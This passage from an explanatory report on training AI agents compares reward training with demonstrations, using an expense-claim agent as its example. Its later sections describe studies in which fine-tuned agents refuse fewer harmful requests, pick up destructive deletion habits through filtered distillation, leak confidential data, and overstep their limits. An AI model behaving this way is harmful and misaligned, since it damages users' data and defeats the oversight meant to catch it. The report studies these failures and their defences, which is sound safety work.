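The graded reward in that experiment came partly from experts' judgement and partly from an automatic measure of the search results. For about 100 pairs of questions and rewritten queries, the experts rated the search results from 0 to 2 and explained their ratings. Their explanations became four criteria, such as whether the rewritten query kept the important names and dates. A judge model applied these criteria throughout training, so the experts' work didn't grow with the number of attempts.

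The combination improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% compared with simpler rewards. These gains can't be credited to the experts alone. Bansal and colleagues also designed the method for financial services but tested it on general knowledge questions with known answers, where judging a search is much easier.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from different authors more directly. They trained a model with about 7 billion weights on 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote.

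| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as those written by people, but only when the model could consult a reference answer. Expert knowledge was therefore still useful, even when experts didn't write the criteria. In a separate experiment, general criteria such as "the response is concise" did worse than criteria written for each question.

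GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards and also judged the main evaluation, so part of the improvement may come from answers that suit this judge. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the trained models also improved on multiple-choice science questions. All of these tests used single answers rather than long tasks with tools. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training with expert-written rubrics also improved the results of models with 4 billion to 235 billion weights on unfamiliar agent benchmarks.

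Rewards from a model are only useful if the model judges roughly as an expert would. To measure this, Gunjal and colleagues used about 3,000 medical questions, pairing answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. They counted how often a judge model scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and the smallest judges improved most. But picking out a deliberately altered answer is probably easier than ranking eight real attempts with different faults.

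A firm should therefore compare the judge with its own trainers on real claims, but a single agreement rate can mislead it. Suppose a trainer accepts 80 of 100 claims. A judge that accepts everything agrees with her 80% of the time, yet it accepts all 20 claims she rejected. Counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately is more useful. Before training, Bansal and colleagues similarly tested whether their judge ranked strong queries above weak ones, as the experts had.

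### Does reward teach more transferable skills than copying?

Many researchers expect training with rewards, whatever their source, to teach skills that carry over to new situations better than copying demonstrations does. Much of this belief goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. The study used a card game, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and a navigation task in city streets, each with a text version and an image version.

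The researchers first taught the basics to a model with 11 billion weights by having it copy demonstrations. They then trained one version on more demonstrations and another with rewards, using the same amount of computing for each. After this training, they changed the rules. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10, but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, "left" and "right" replaced compass directions.

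| Test with changed rules | Shared starting point | After more copying | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card game figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the accuracy of single steps. Copying greatly reduced accuracy in the navigation task, where the model could no longer use the new commands. Rewards improved performance by a much smaller amount, especially in the card game.

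Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained to copy solutions with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved no puzzles when the instructions replaced these words with numbers or letters. The researchers then built a test that asked for numbers but accepted only the old words, and one model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the instructions because they had never changed during training.

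Varying the command words in the demonstrations fixed this, raising the same model's success rate with letters as commands from 0% to 92%. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles. With both changes, copying demonstrations worked better than reward training on nearly all the tests.

The expense agent could easily develop the same fault. If every instruction gives a limit of $250, the agent can learn the number and ignore the sentence that contains it. When the firm lowers the limit to $200, the agent will keep submitting claims of $230. The trainer can avoid this by stating different limits in her demonstrations and following each one.

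Lin and colleagues' comparison isn't entirely fair to reward training. In Sokoban, they gave the full reward when a move matched the expert's move, not when the agent solved the puzzle. This step score penalises other good solutions and makes reward training resemble copying. One model reached only 43% on ordinary puzzles after this training, compared with 99% after copying the improved demonstrations, so reward training was a weak baseline. The written reasoning also came from a model that had already learned each task through rewards.

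*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies also differ because Chu and colleagues' demonstrations didn't contain long written reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reward training has the advantage in models that handle images and text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the demonstrations.

The amount of data matters as well. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward training typically uses several attempts at each question, while copying often uses just one correct answer. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Rewards raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and copying one correct answer per problem did worse. Copying about 39,000 correct answers, the same number that reward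 training had used, nearly closed the gap, and adding about 98,000 wrong answers closed it completely.

Surprisingly, copying wrong answers helps. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because many contain correct steps before the mistake. They also found that larger collections include more of the rare solution methods, and that these methods help on other tasks. Copying wrong answers may do less harm in mathematics than in other work. A wrong expense claim can contain good steps too, but copying all of it would also teach the agent to enter the wrong amount.

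Training on their best collection of demonstrations worked even better than reward training, but 90% of that collection came from a model trained with rewards. Together with Lin and colleagues' results, this suggests that copying can pass on transferable skills if the demonstrations are varied, numerous and well reasoned. It is less clear that copying could have produced those skills without a reward-trained model to learn from.

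### How far rewards carry agents into new software

Even reward training improves agents mainly in the environments they trained in. Xi and colleagues found that after training on easy shopping tasks, the larger of their two models scored 60.1 points higher on hard ones. But in environments the models hadn't trained in, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

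Transfer was better between similar jobs. Learning to answer questions with a search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.59 to 47.07, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the same score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list. The expense agent could develop the same dependence if its training portal lists every available button.

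In preliminary experiments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the agent got worse in other environments as it improved in the one it was trained in. The experiments used a different model and partly different environments, which may explain why the results are worse. Training transferred best from environments with a lot of information on each screen and plans that took many steps. Realism didn't determine how well training transferred, and the puzzle game Sokoban prepared the agent for a simulated laboratory better than a more realistic simulated household did. Adding irrelevant details to the screens also helped, so the expense trainer might leave some notices and old messages in her copy of the portal.

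The two studies show that rewards don't guarantee transfer. Neither compared its agents with agents that had learned the same tasks by copying alone, so we can't tell from these studies whether copying would have done better.

### What reward adds when copying comes first

Developers often train agents to copy demonstrations first, then train them with rewards. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) uses agents with 5 million to 50 million weights, which are random at first. All the agents' skill therefore comes from the two stages, which makes the contribution of each stage easier to see.

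In the first stage, an agent copies successful trajectories from a much larger model. In the second, it acts for itself and learns from rewards through PPO. The researchers used three environments: Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and Alfworld-Dialogue, in which the agent gets incomplete household instructions and has to ask for what is missing.

| Environment | Copying only, largest set of demonstrations | Copying, then rewards | Teacher |
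|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements | about 8.7 | 14.3 | 12 |
| WebShop, tasks completed | 56.8% | 50.0% | 70% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue, unseen tasks completed | 51.5% | 74.4% | 67.9% |

The agents in the third column had copied only a quarter to about half as many demonstrated steps as those in the second. In Crafter and Alfworld-Dialogue, practice with rewards more than made up for this, and the agents outperformed their teachers. Copying doesn't directly encourage an agent to do better than its teacher, but a reward favours any method that works. The Alfworld-Dialogue result is the most convincing because it comes from a separate set of test tasks, while the reward results for Crafter and WebShop come from attempts during training.

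The same Alfworld-Dialogue agent had improved from completing about half of its 60 validation tasks to completing 93.3% of them, but it completed only 74.4% of the 134 test tasks. Scores on tasks that developers have watched throughout training can overstate how well an agent will do on new ones.

The WebShop results show that rewards don't always make up for having fewer demonstrations. Sorokin and colleagues also tried having the agent keep copying the teacher's language while it learned from rewards. This raised its WebShop result to 67.2% but lowered its validation result in Alfworld-Dialogue to 83.3%.

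The quality of the agents' writing didn't affect the reward, which measured only what they achieved. After copying, none of the Crafter agent's responses to 64 fixed prompts repeated the marker that announces an action. After further training on the reward alone, 72% did. When copying continued during reward training, 3% did, although that agent had also trained for a shorter time. An expense agent with a similar fault might file correct claims with unreadable notes, and the test program wouldn't detect the problem.

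In a version of Crafter with images, the agent earned 8.96 achievements after learning by copying. After fifty million decisions with rewards and continued copying, it earned 18.48, and after a billion, 19.19. For comparison, the researchers cite published results of 16.90 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.00 for Claude Opus 5, two leading general models that played from text descriptions. These results can't be ranked directly against the agent's because the inputs and test procedures differed. The tiny agent had also practised this one game far longer than a firm could let an agent practise on a slow copy of its expense portal.

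### When trainers still prefer demonstrations

An agent can't learn a task from rewards if it never solves it. Liu and colleagues therefore needed a model that sometimes succeeded in each environment. In the online shop, 20 rounds of reward training raised the model's success rate from near zero to 34.4%. In the simulated laboratory, the success rate stayed near zero even after long training, so they had to start with expert demonstrations. Chu and colleagues had the same problem in the card game. Without first learning by copying, their model wrote long, rambling answers that the grader couldn't use, and every attempt at reward training failed.

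The first stage, training on demonstrations, can be short. Lin and colleagues used just ten training steps before switching to rewards. But Chu and colleagues found that reward training couldn't fix a model that had copied so much that it always fell back on the old rules. In Sorokin and colleagues' smallest experiments, agents completed 0.8% to 3.4% of the shopping tasks after copying roughly 1,200 to 2,200 demonstrated steps. That is close to the 2% to 3% success rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted before training with rewards. For expense claims of 20 steps, that many steps would take about 60 to 110 demonstrations, and a model that can already read should need fewer.

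Demonstrations also make sense when no grader is reliable. Suppose the expense agent has to tell an employee why the firm won't pay for the minibar. A trainer can write several good messages in an hour, but a test program can't judge the tone of the agent's messages. The argument for demonstrations is weaker than it used to be, since training with rubrics beat imitating expert answers by a wide margin in Gunjal and colleagues' medical tests. But a rubric is only worth writing if the trainer can say what makes a message good and the judge model applies her criteria correctly.

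Cost and equipment also affect whether developers use demonstrations or reinforcement learning. A founder told Barber and Denain that AI developers who trail the leaders are more interested in demonstrations, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Developers can use environments for both methods, because they can save an agent's successful attempts as demonstrations for another model. If the expense agent solves a difficult hotel claim once in 128 attempts, the trainer can check that trajectory and add it to the next set of demonstrations.

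## What does a model learn from task demonstrations besides the task?

The expense trainer recorded only valid claims, so none of her demonstrations shows a refusal. If an employee asks the agent to change the date on a restaurant receipt so that a family dinner falls within a business trip, the agent may do it, even though the model might have refused before training. Training can also weaken abilities that the demonstrations never used, such as answering ordinary questions from staff. When another model produced the demonstrations, the agent can pick up habits from that model that no single demonstration shows.

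### Weaker refusals

AI developers train their general models to decline harmful requests. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still do this after learning harmless agent work. They trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on demonstrations of ordinary web tasks, then gave them 63 harmful tasks on simulated websites, such as buying illegal goods, posting insults and sharing pirated files. Each task takes at most four steps. In one case, an agent uploaded a file of sensitive medical information although the page warned against sharing private data.

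| Model | Harmless web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training. On this test, the refusal rate fell only for Llama, although Hahm and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning consistently lowers it. Refusals rose from two to three for GLM and from two to eight for Qwen. Before training, GLM and Qwen had rarely refused and had mostly failed at the harmful tasks they tried, so training made them more dangerous mainly by making them more capable.

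Greater skill explains part of Llama's result too. It completed 24 more harmful tasks than before, while its refusals fell by only 15. The other nine come from a drop in tasks it neither refused nor completed.

The evidence for weaker refusals is more consistent in programming. Hahm and colleagues trained the same three models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on harmless coding tasks, then tested them on about 2,000 harmful requests, such as deleting a system file. All five models refused fewer of these requests and carried out more of them. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from about 40% to 37%.

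Some of the exact figures are uncertain because two of the paper's tables give different results for the same trained Llama agent. In the first, it completes 61.9% of the harmful web tasks, refuses 7.9% of them, and scores 71.8% on the harmless coding test. In the second, those figures are 76.2%, 0% and 84.3%. The paper doesn't explain the differences, though harmful completions rise after training in both tables. The web agents' prompt also told them to "try your best not to reject user's demand", which probably lowered refusals both before and after training, so an agent with a more neutral prompt might behave differently.

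A model can become less likely to refuse even if nobody changes its weights. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, both with and without tools. With tools, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar problem with skills, which are reusable guidance for a procedure. Harmless skills that improved five models' ordinary work also led them to take more unsafe actions on harmful requests. Knowing how to do something seems to make an agent more likely to do it, whether the knowledge is in its weights or its prompt.

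### How the first words decide a refusal

Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave on the web test began with "I cannot". A model writes one token at a time, and each token affects those that follow, so an answer that starts this way will probably continue as a refusal. Demonstrations of web tasks start with a command or a note about which button to click. Supervised fine-tuning on them makes those openings more likely, even in response to harmful requests.

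Suppose the untrained expense model starts its answer to the receipt request with "I cannot" 70% of the time. After several hundred demonstrations that all begin with an action, that might fall to 5%. The model may still recognise the fraud, but by then it will usually have started carrying out the request.

To test this account, Hahm and colleagues made the trained Llama agent start every answer with "I can't". It then refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also refused harmless ones, and its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. In programming, the same words raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%, so the opening words aren't the only thing that determines whether the agent refuses.

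Hahm and colleagues also examined the trained models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe still registered harm at phrases such as "hacking tools" in a request, but by the point where the answer begins, it classified the activity as harmless. This suggests that the models could still detect harm but no longer acted on it. The researchers trained the probe on chat requests because they had few harmful web requests, so its readings may be imprecise.

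Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that stops harmful work without stopping ordinary work. GPT-4o proposes five openings at a time, and the researchers test each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. The best openings become examples for the next round, and after up to 20 rounds the researchers keep the one with the highest combined score. For Llama's web agent, the chosen opening was a sentence about helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones.

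On average, PING raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points in web tasks and 44.6 in programming. It lowered success on harmless tasks only slightly, by 1.8 points on average and by no more than 5. The protection was uneven, however. With PING, Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks, while its coding agent refused only 35.6%. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 39.1%.

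The position of the text also matters. When Hahm and colleagues put a similar sentence at the end of the user's request instead of the start of Llama's answer, the web agent refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks. Developers often can't control how a commercial model's answer starts, so the researchers had to use the end of the request for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The sentence worked much better there than it had for Llama.

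### Abilities lost in training

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so changing them to make it better at expense claims can make it worse at writing code or following unusual instructions. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and programming. They repeated this with dozens of models under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task and kept nearly all its other abilities, while with supervised fine-tuning it lost much more of them for the same improvement.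 A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far each method moves the policy. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities before and after training:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σₐ π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a))

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over all possible actions a. The researchers average the result over situations from the new task.

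For example, suppose the expense agent has filled in the amount and has to move to the next field. Clicking that field and pressing Tab both work, but clicking "Submit" is a mistake. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Action | Before training | After rewards | After copying a trainer who uses Tab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the next field | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Press Tab | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
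| Click "Submit" too early | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence from the original policy | 0 | 0.58 | 2.63 |

Both trained policies are right 98% of the time. The one trained with rewards still mostly clicks, because it learned from its own attempts and most of the successful ones were clicks. Training on demonstrations moved the other policy away from clicking, even though clicking already worked. That policy's divergence is more than four times as large, and according to Shenfeld and colleagues it should forget more.

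The researchers tested the idea on a small image task in which several answers counted as correct. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. The researchers then calculated which correct answers would change the network's behavior least, and a network trained to copy those answers forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A network trained to copy the answers of a model that had learned from rewards forgot as little as that model had. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the demonstrations are from what the model would already do, not on copying itself.

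The evidence is weaker for language models, where the divergence explained 71% of the variation. The mathematical proof in *RL's Razor* also concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the image task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) repeated the comparison on science questions with a model of the same size. It also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but concluded that the KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster than reinforcement learning, but damaged more of the internal connections that the model used for its earlier abilities.

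### Gentler copying

Part of the difference may come from making each adjustment to the weights too large. Developers usually choose the learning rate, which scales these adjustments, to get the best score on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that a lower rate reduces forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but that the model then scores lower on the new task, even with more training.

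Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They revisited the strongest case of forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, a Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions. With a different learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update), supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting. In another test, a model with 7 billion weights trained to use tools scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task with gentler settings, but lost 9.27 fewer points on its earlier abilities.

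Joshi and colleagues also found a case where gentle settings weren't enough. On questions from the US bar exam, supervised fine-tuning at its best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration. This method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, and it was less sensitive to the choice of settings.

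These results weaken the claim that copying must cause forgetting, but they don't refute *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings, though on a smaller model, and Joshi and colleagues mostly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation rather than with reinforcement learning. It seems safest to conclude that learning from the model's own attempts leaves more room for error, but careful copying can often do nearly as well.

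Joshi and colleagues tested nine earlier abilities, two of which were refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around those refusals. Most of the losses were in tasks, including these two, where the model had to write an answer rather than choose one from a list. Weaker refusals may therefore be partly due to ordinary forgetting. Hahm and colleagues report only one set of training settings, so we can't tell from their experiment how many refusals gentler training would have preserved.

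### A habit that no demonstration shows

Developers often use distillation, in which a student model trains on the output of a teacher model. Even if they delete every trajectory that contains a harmful action, the student may still learn harmful behavior. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student could pick up a teacher's preferences from sequences of unrelated numbers, mainly when both came from the same base model. They called this subliminal learning. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether the same can happen with an agent's actions.

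In one experiment, researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to delete things. The right answer to each of its 150 training tasks, such as handling a spam account or a file with malicious code, was a destructive action. This model then served as a teacher, writing 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. Some of these plans were still destructive, such as a proposal to delete an incident review file when the task was to record the review's outcome.

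The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the rest. In one plan that passed the filter, the teacher used a report tool to record the results of a load test.

The student then faced 100 unclear situations, such as a suspicious file, where it could take either destructive or harmless actions. Its first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

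Some of that increase comes from the teacher's terse style rather than its habit. The teacher's plans were only about 9 to 14 words long and usually named a single action. A student that copies this style acts at once, and sometimes the action is destructive. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive action with a reversible one, such as archiving a file. They also trained a teacher on random harmless tasks. They then tested all the students in a simulation where the agent could look things up before acting and its actions had effects.

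| Student's teacher | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, simulation | Simulated runs that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher (untrained model) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the simulation, the control students' first actions were almost as cautious as the untrained model's, but those of the deleting teacher's students were less cautious. The 20-point difference between the last two rows in that column is the best evidence that the students picked up something specific to their teacher.

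The size of the effect depends heavily on chance. Dang and colleagues ran the main experiment three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The students chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. The effects are also smaller than in the first version of the paper, which tested only 20 situations. An apparent difference between large and small teachers disappeared in the larger test, and the researchers withdrew a claim about how the range of available actions affects the transfer.

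It is unclear how the student picks up the habit despite the filter. The mix of tasks left after filtering may carry information about the teacher, because the filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. But with models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most plans and students still picked up the habit. The visible actions don't explain it either, since the remaining plans were, if anything, more cautious than those from the reversible teacher. Another possibility is that copying any of a teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, and similar weights produce similar behaviour on other tasks.

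If that is right, a student from a different model family should be harder to affect. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for untrained Qwen. This is weak evidence for transfer between families, because one of the student's three training runs scored only 3.6%, and the average increase of 9 points is smaller than the 15 points that the random teacher added to a Llama student.

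A better filter didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another model check the remaining plans for any hint of destruction. In a trial, this model had caught all five harmful plans written without the forbidden words, but it found only one more plan to remove from the training data. The average afterwards was 41.8%, no improvement on 35.5%.

A teacher model for the expense agent might habitually delete claims that look like duplicates. A developer could train a student model only on examples of the teacher processing ordinary lunch claims and still get an agent that deletes an employee's second taxi fare instead of asking about it. An explicit rule against deleting claims would probably help, because Dang and colleagues' student models nearly always obeyed when the task forbade destructive actions.

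### Harmless trajectories from a harmful set

Dang and colleagues trained their teacher to misbehave. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) instead used an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to write trajectories in which an agent oversteps its limits. For example, an agent that has to analyse students' quiz answers finds a busy program belonging to another service and slows it down to free up the computer. Gemini then removed the harmful steps from these trajectories to make a second set. It also wrote a third set that was harmless from the start.

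Each set had about 1,000 examples. Dixit trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on each set, then ran every trained model 1,000 times through a scenario in which an agent could leak confidential information. ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, served as a control.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
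| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the intention behind the data is spread across the whole trajectory, perhaps in the choice and order of tools, so cutting single actions can't remove it.

A simpler explanation may lie in Gemini's filtering instructions, which were to remove both the harmful steps and the agent's checks on its own permissions. The filtered trajectories may therefore show an agent that never checks what it is allowed to access, and a model could learn carelessness from that without any hidden signal. Removing only the harmful steps would help distinguish these explanations.

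The experiment has other limits. It used one base model and one prompt per scenario, although small changes in wording can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. The error margins cover variation between test runs but not between training runs, which differed greatly in Dang and colleagues' experiment. The trajectories contained no written reasoning, unlike those of most current agents. Claude judged the results, but a Gemini judge found a similar difference between the two sets of harmless data.

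Dixit's results point in the same direction as Dang and colleagues', on a much larger model. They are not a replication, because the teacher, the training data and the measured behaviour are all different. In both cases, a reviewer who approved each trajectory separately would have missed the problem.

### When narrow training spreads

The leaks had no obvious connection to the trajectories Dixit used for training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described an earlier and more dramatic case of such spreading, called emergent misalignment. After they trained models to write insecure code, the models gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Demonstrations of cheating on tests can have similar effects.

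Dixit cites an explanation that Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026. A model can fit the insecure code either by learning only to write bad code or by becoming harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues found that the general change is easier to learn and more stable, so training tends to produce it. Similarly, an expense agent trained on padded claims might learn to deceive people in general, because that takes a smaller or simpler change than learning to cheat only on taxi fares.

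The spread isn't always so broad. Dixit's models didn't scheme or pretend to be aligned in any of the tests for those behaviours, and they attempted blackmail in less than 3% of runs. Dang and colleagues' student models rarely broke an explicit prohibition, so they hadn't become generally destructive. Insecure code also differs from the filtered data in these two studies because a competent reviewer could find the fault by reading the code.

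### What fine-tuning does whatever the data

When leaks increase after a model is trained on demonstrations, some of the increase could come from fine-tuning of any kind. Dixit's comparison roughly separates the causes. Training on the filtered harmful data raised leaks by 20 percentage points. ToolACE alone added 2.7 of these, which is an estimate of the effect of ordinary tool-use training. Gemini's harmless trajectories added another 8.2, which leaves 9.1 points for whatever remained of the harmful instructions.

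In the simulation by Dang and colleagues, the general effect was smaller. Training on the reversible teacher's plans raised the share of destructive first actions by 1.7 points, and the teacher's habit added another 20 points. The general effect was much larger when students had to commit to a plan without looking anything up, so a firm that tests its agent only on single answers could mistake a hasty style for a dangerous habit.

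Hahm and colleagues didn't include a control of this kind. They found more harm after training on harmless tasks, but they didn't test whether other harmless data, with more varied openings or a few refusals, would have had the same effect.

None of these three experiments involved training a frontier model from 2026. The largest open model was Dixit's Llama, and the two commercial models date from 2024. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings about forgetting hold for the largest models. The Claude Opus 4.6 result is about tool use, so we can't use it to answer the question about training.

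### Adding safety examples

An obvious remedy is to include refusals in the demonstrations. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took 5% of a model's earlier safety examples, had the model write new answers to them, and mixed these into its mathematics training, which helped preserve its safety. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that repeating earlier material during training reduced forgetting, though in models with only 6 million weights.

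Too much safety training can make an agent much less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model got much worse at using tools after training on AgentAlign, a collection of safety examples for agents. Its success rate on a test requiring a series of function calls fell from 64% to 17%, because it had learned to refuse or avoid using tools. AgentAlign's original evaluation showed little loss, but it used easier tasks. Anyone who adds safety examples therefore needs to test the agent on real work as well as on harmful requests.

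What counts as safe also matters. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) mostly uses requests that are legitimate but risky. For example, when a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete files, a safe agent finds out which ones are important before deleting any. Plaut trained four open models to prefer safer trajectories, then trained them again to prefer more helpful ones. On average, 84% of the improvement in safety remained. If helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.0 and safety training alone gave 2.0, a model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score 1.84.

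This result need not conflict with Hahm and colleagues' because the two experiments measure different things. Training that rewards task completion discourages refusing to buy drugs, since a refusal leaves the task undone, whereas checking which files matter can be part of doing the job well. Plaut also found that the four models behaved unsafely before the extra training, even though their developers had already trained them for safety. No order of training produced models that were both safer and more helpful, although the data included trajectories that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

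For the expense agent, the most useful additions are probably pairs of similar requests. In one, the employee asks the agent to correct a date he mistyped, and the trainer changes it. In the other, he asks it to change the date on the receipt itself, and she refuses and explains why. An agent that always acts or always refuses can't match both examples. She should also demonstrate asking a question when a claim is doubtful.

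Developers can instead strengthen refusals while the agent is running by adjusting the network's internal activity, but it is hard to do this without also blocking harmless actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that the strongest usable adjustment removed 82% to 90% of harmless tool calls in three open models. Checking each proposed action before it takes effect looks more promising. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, such checks reduced violations and preserved the benefit of the skills. A check could stop the expense agent from editing any receipt, however the request is worded.

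### Choosing a teacher and testing the student

Since filtering can fail, a developer should test the teacher before using its trajectories. A success rate won't reveal a habit of deleting things if the teacher never has the choice to delete anything in the test tasks. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in unclear situations, where a bad habit can appear. Human demonstrations avoid the risk of teacher and student sharing a base model, but a model may still have written the accompanying reasoning, as in OpenCUA.

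The choice between well-behaved teachers seems to matter less. Llama leaked in 11.0% of runs after training on Claude's harmless trajectories and in 15.5% after training on Gemini's, and the error margins nearly overlap. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference isn't a good reason to prefer one company's model as a teacher.

General safety tests aren't enough to check the student. Dixit ran four, covering areas such as bias, toxic language and truthfulness. The results worsened by similar amounts whichever data the models were trained on, even though some models leaked three times as often as others. The firm also needs tests that resemble the agent's job, including dishonest claims, apparent duplicates and confidential documents.

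The firm also has to run these tests many times. The least destructive of Dang and colleagues' three main students took a destructive action in 8.8% of unclear situations. An agent with that rate has about a 40% chance of getting through ten such tests without a mistake, and about a 1% chance of getting through 50. If the firm retrains the agent, even on the same data, it should repeat the tests, because a different random seed could produce a much worse agent.

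Checking for lost abilities can take fewer tests and training runs. Joshi and colleagues found that most abilities declined together, so testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals led to the same choice of settings as running all nine tests. They also suggest a search that starts with small batches, lowers the learning rate if earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points, and otherwise raises it. This search took four training runs per task instead of 21, found the best compromise for two of their three tasks, and came within 3 points of it for the third. Nothing they measured during training, including how far the weights had moved, distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

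## How do agents learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task?

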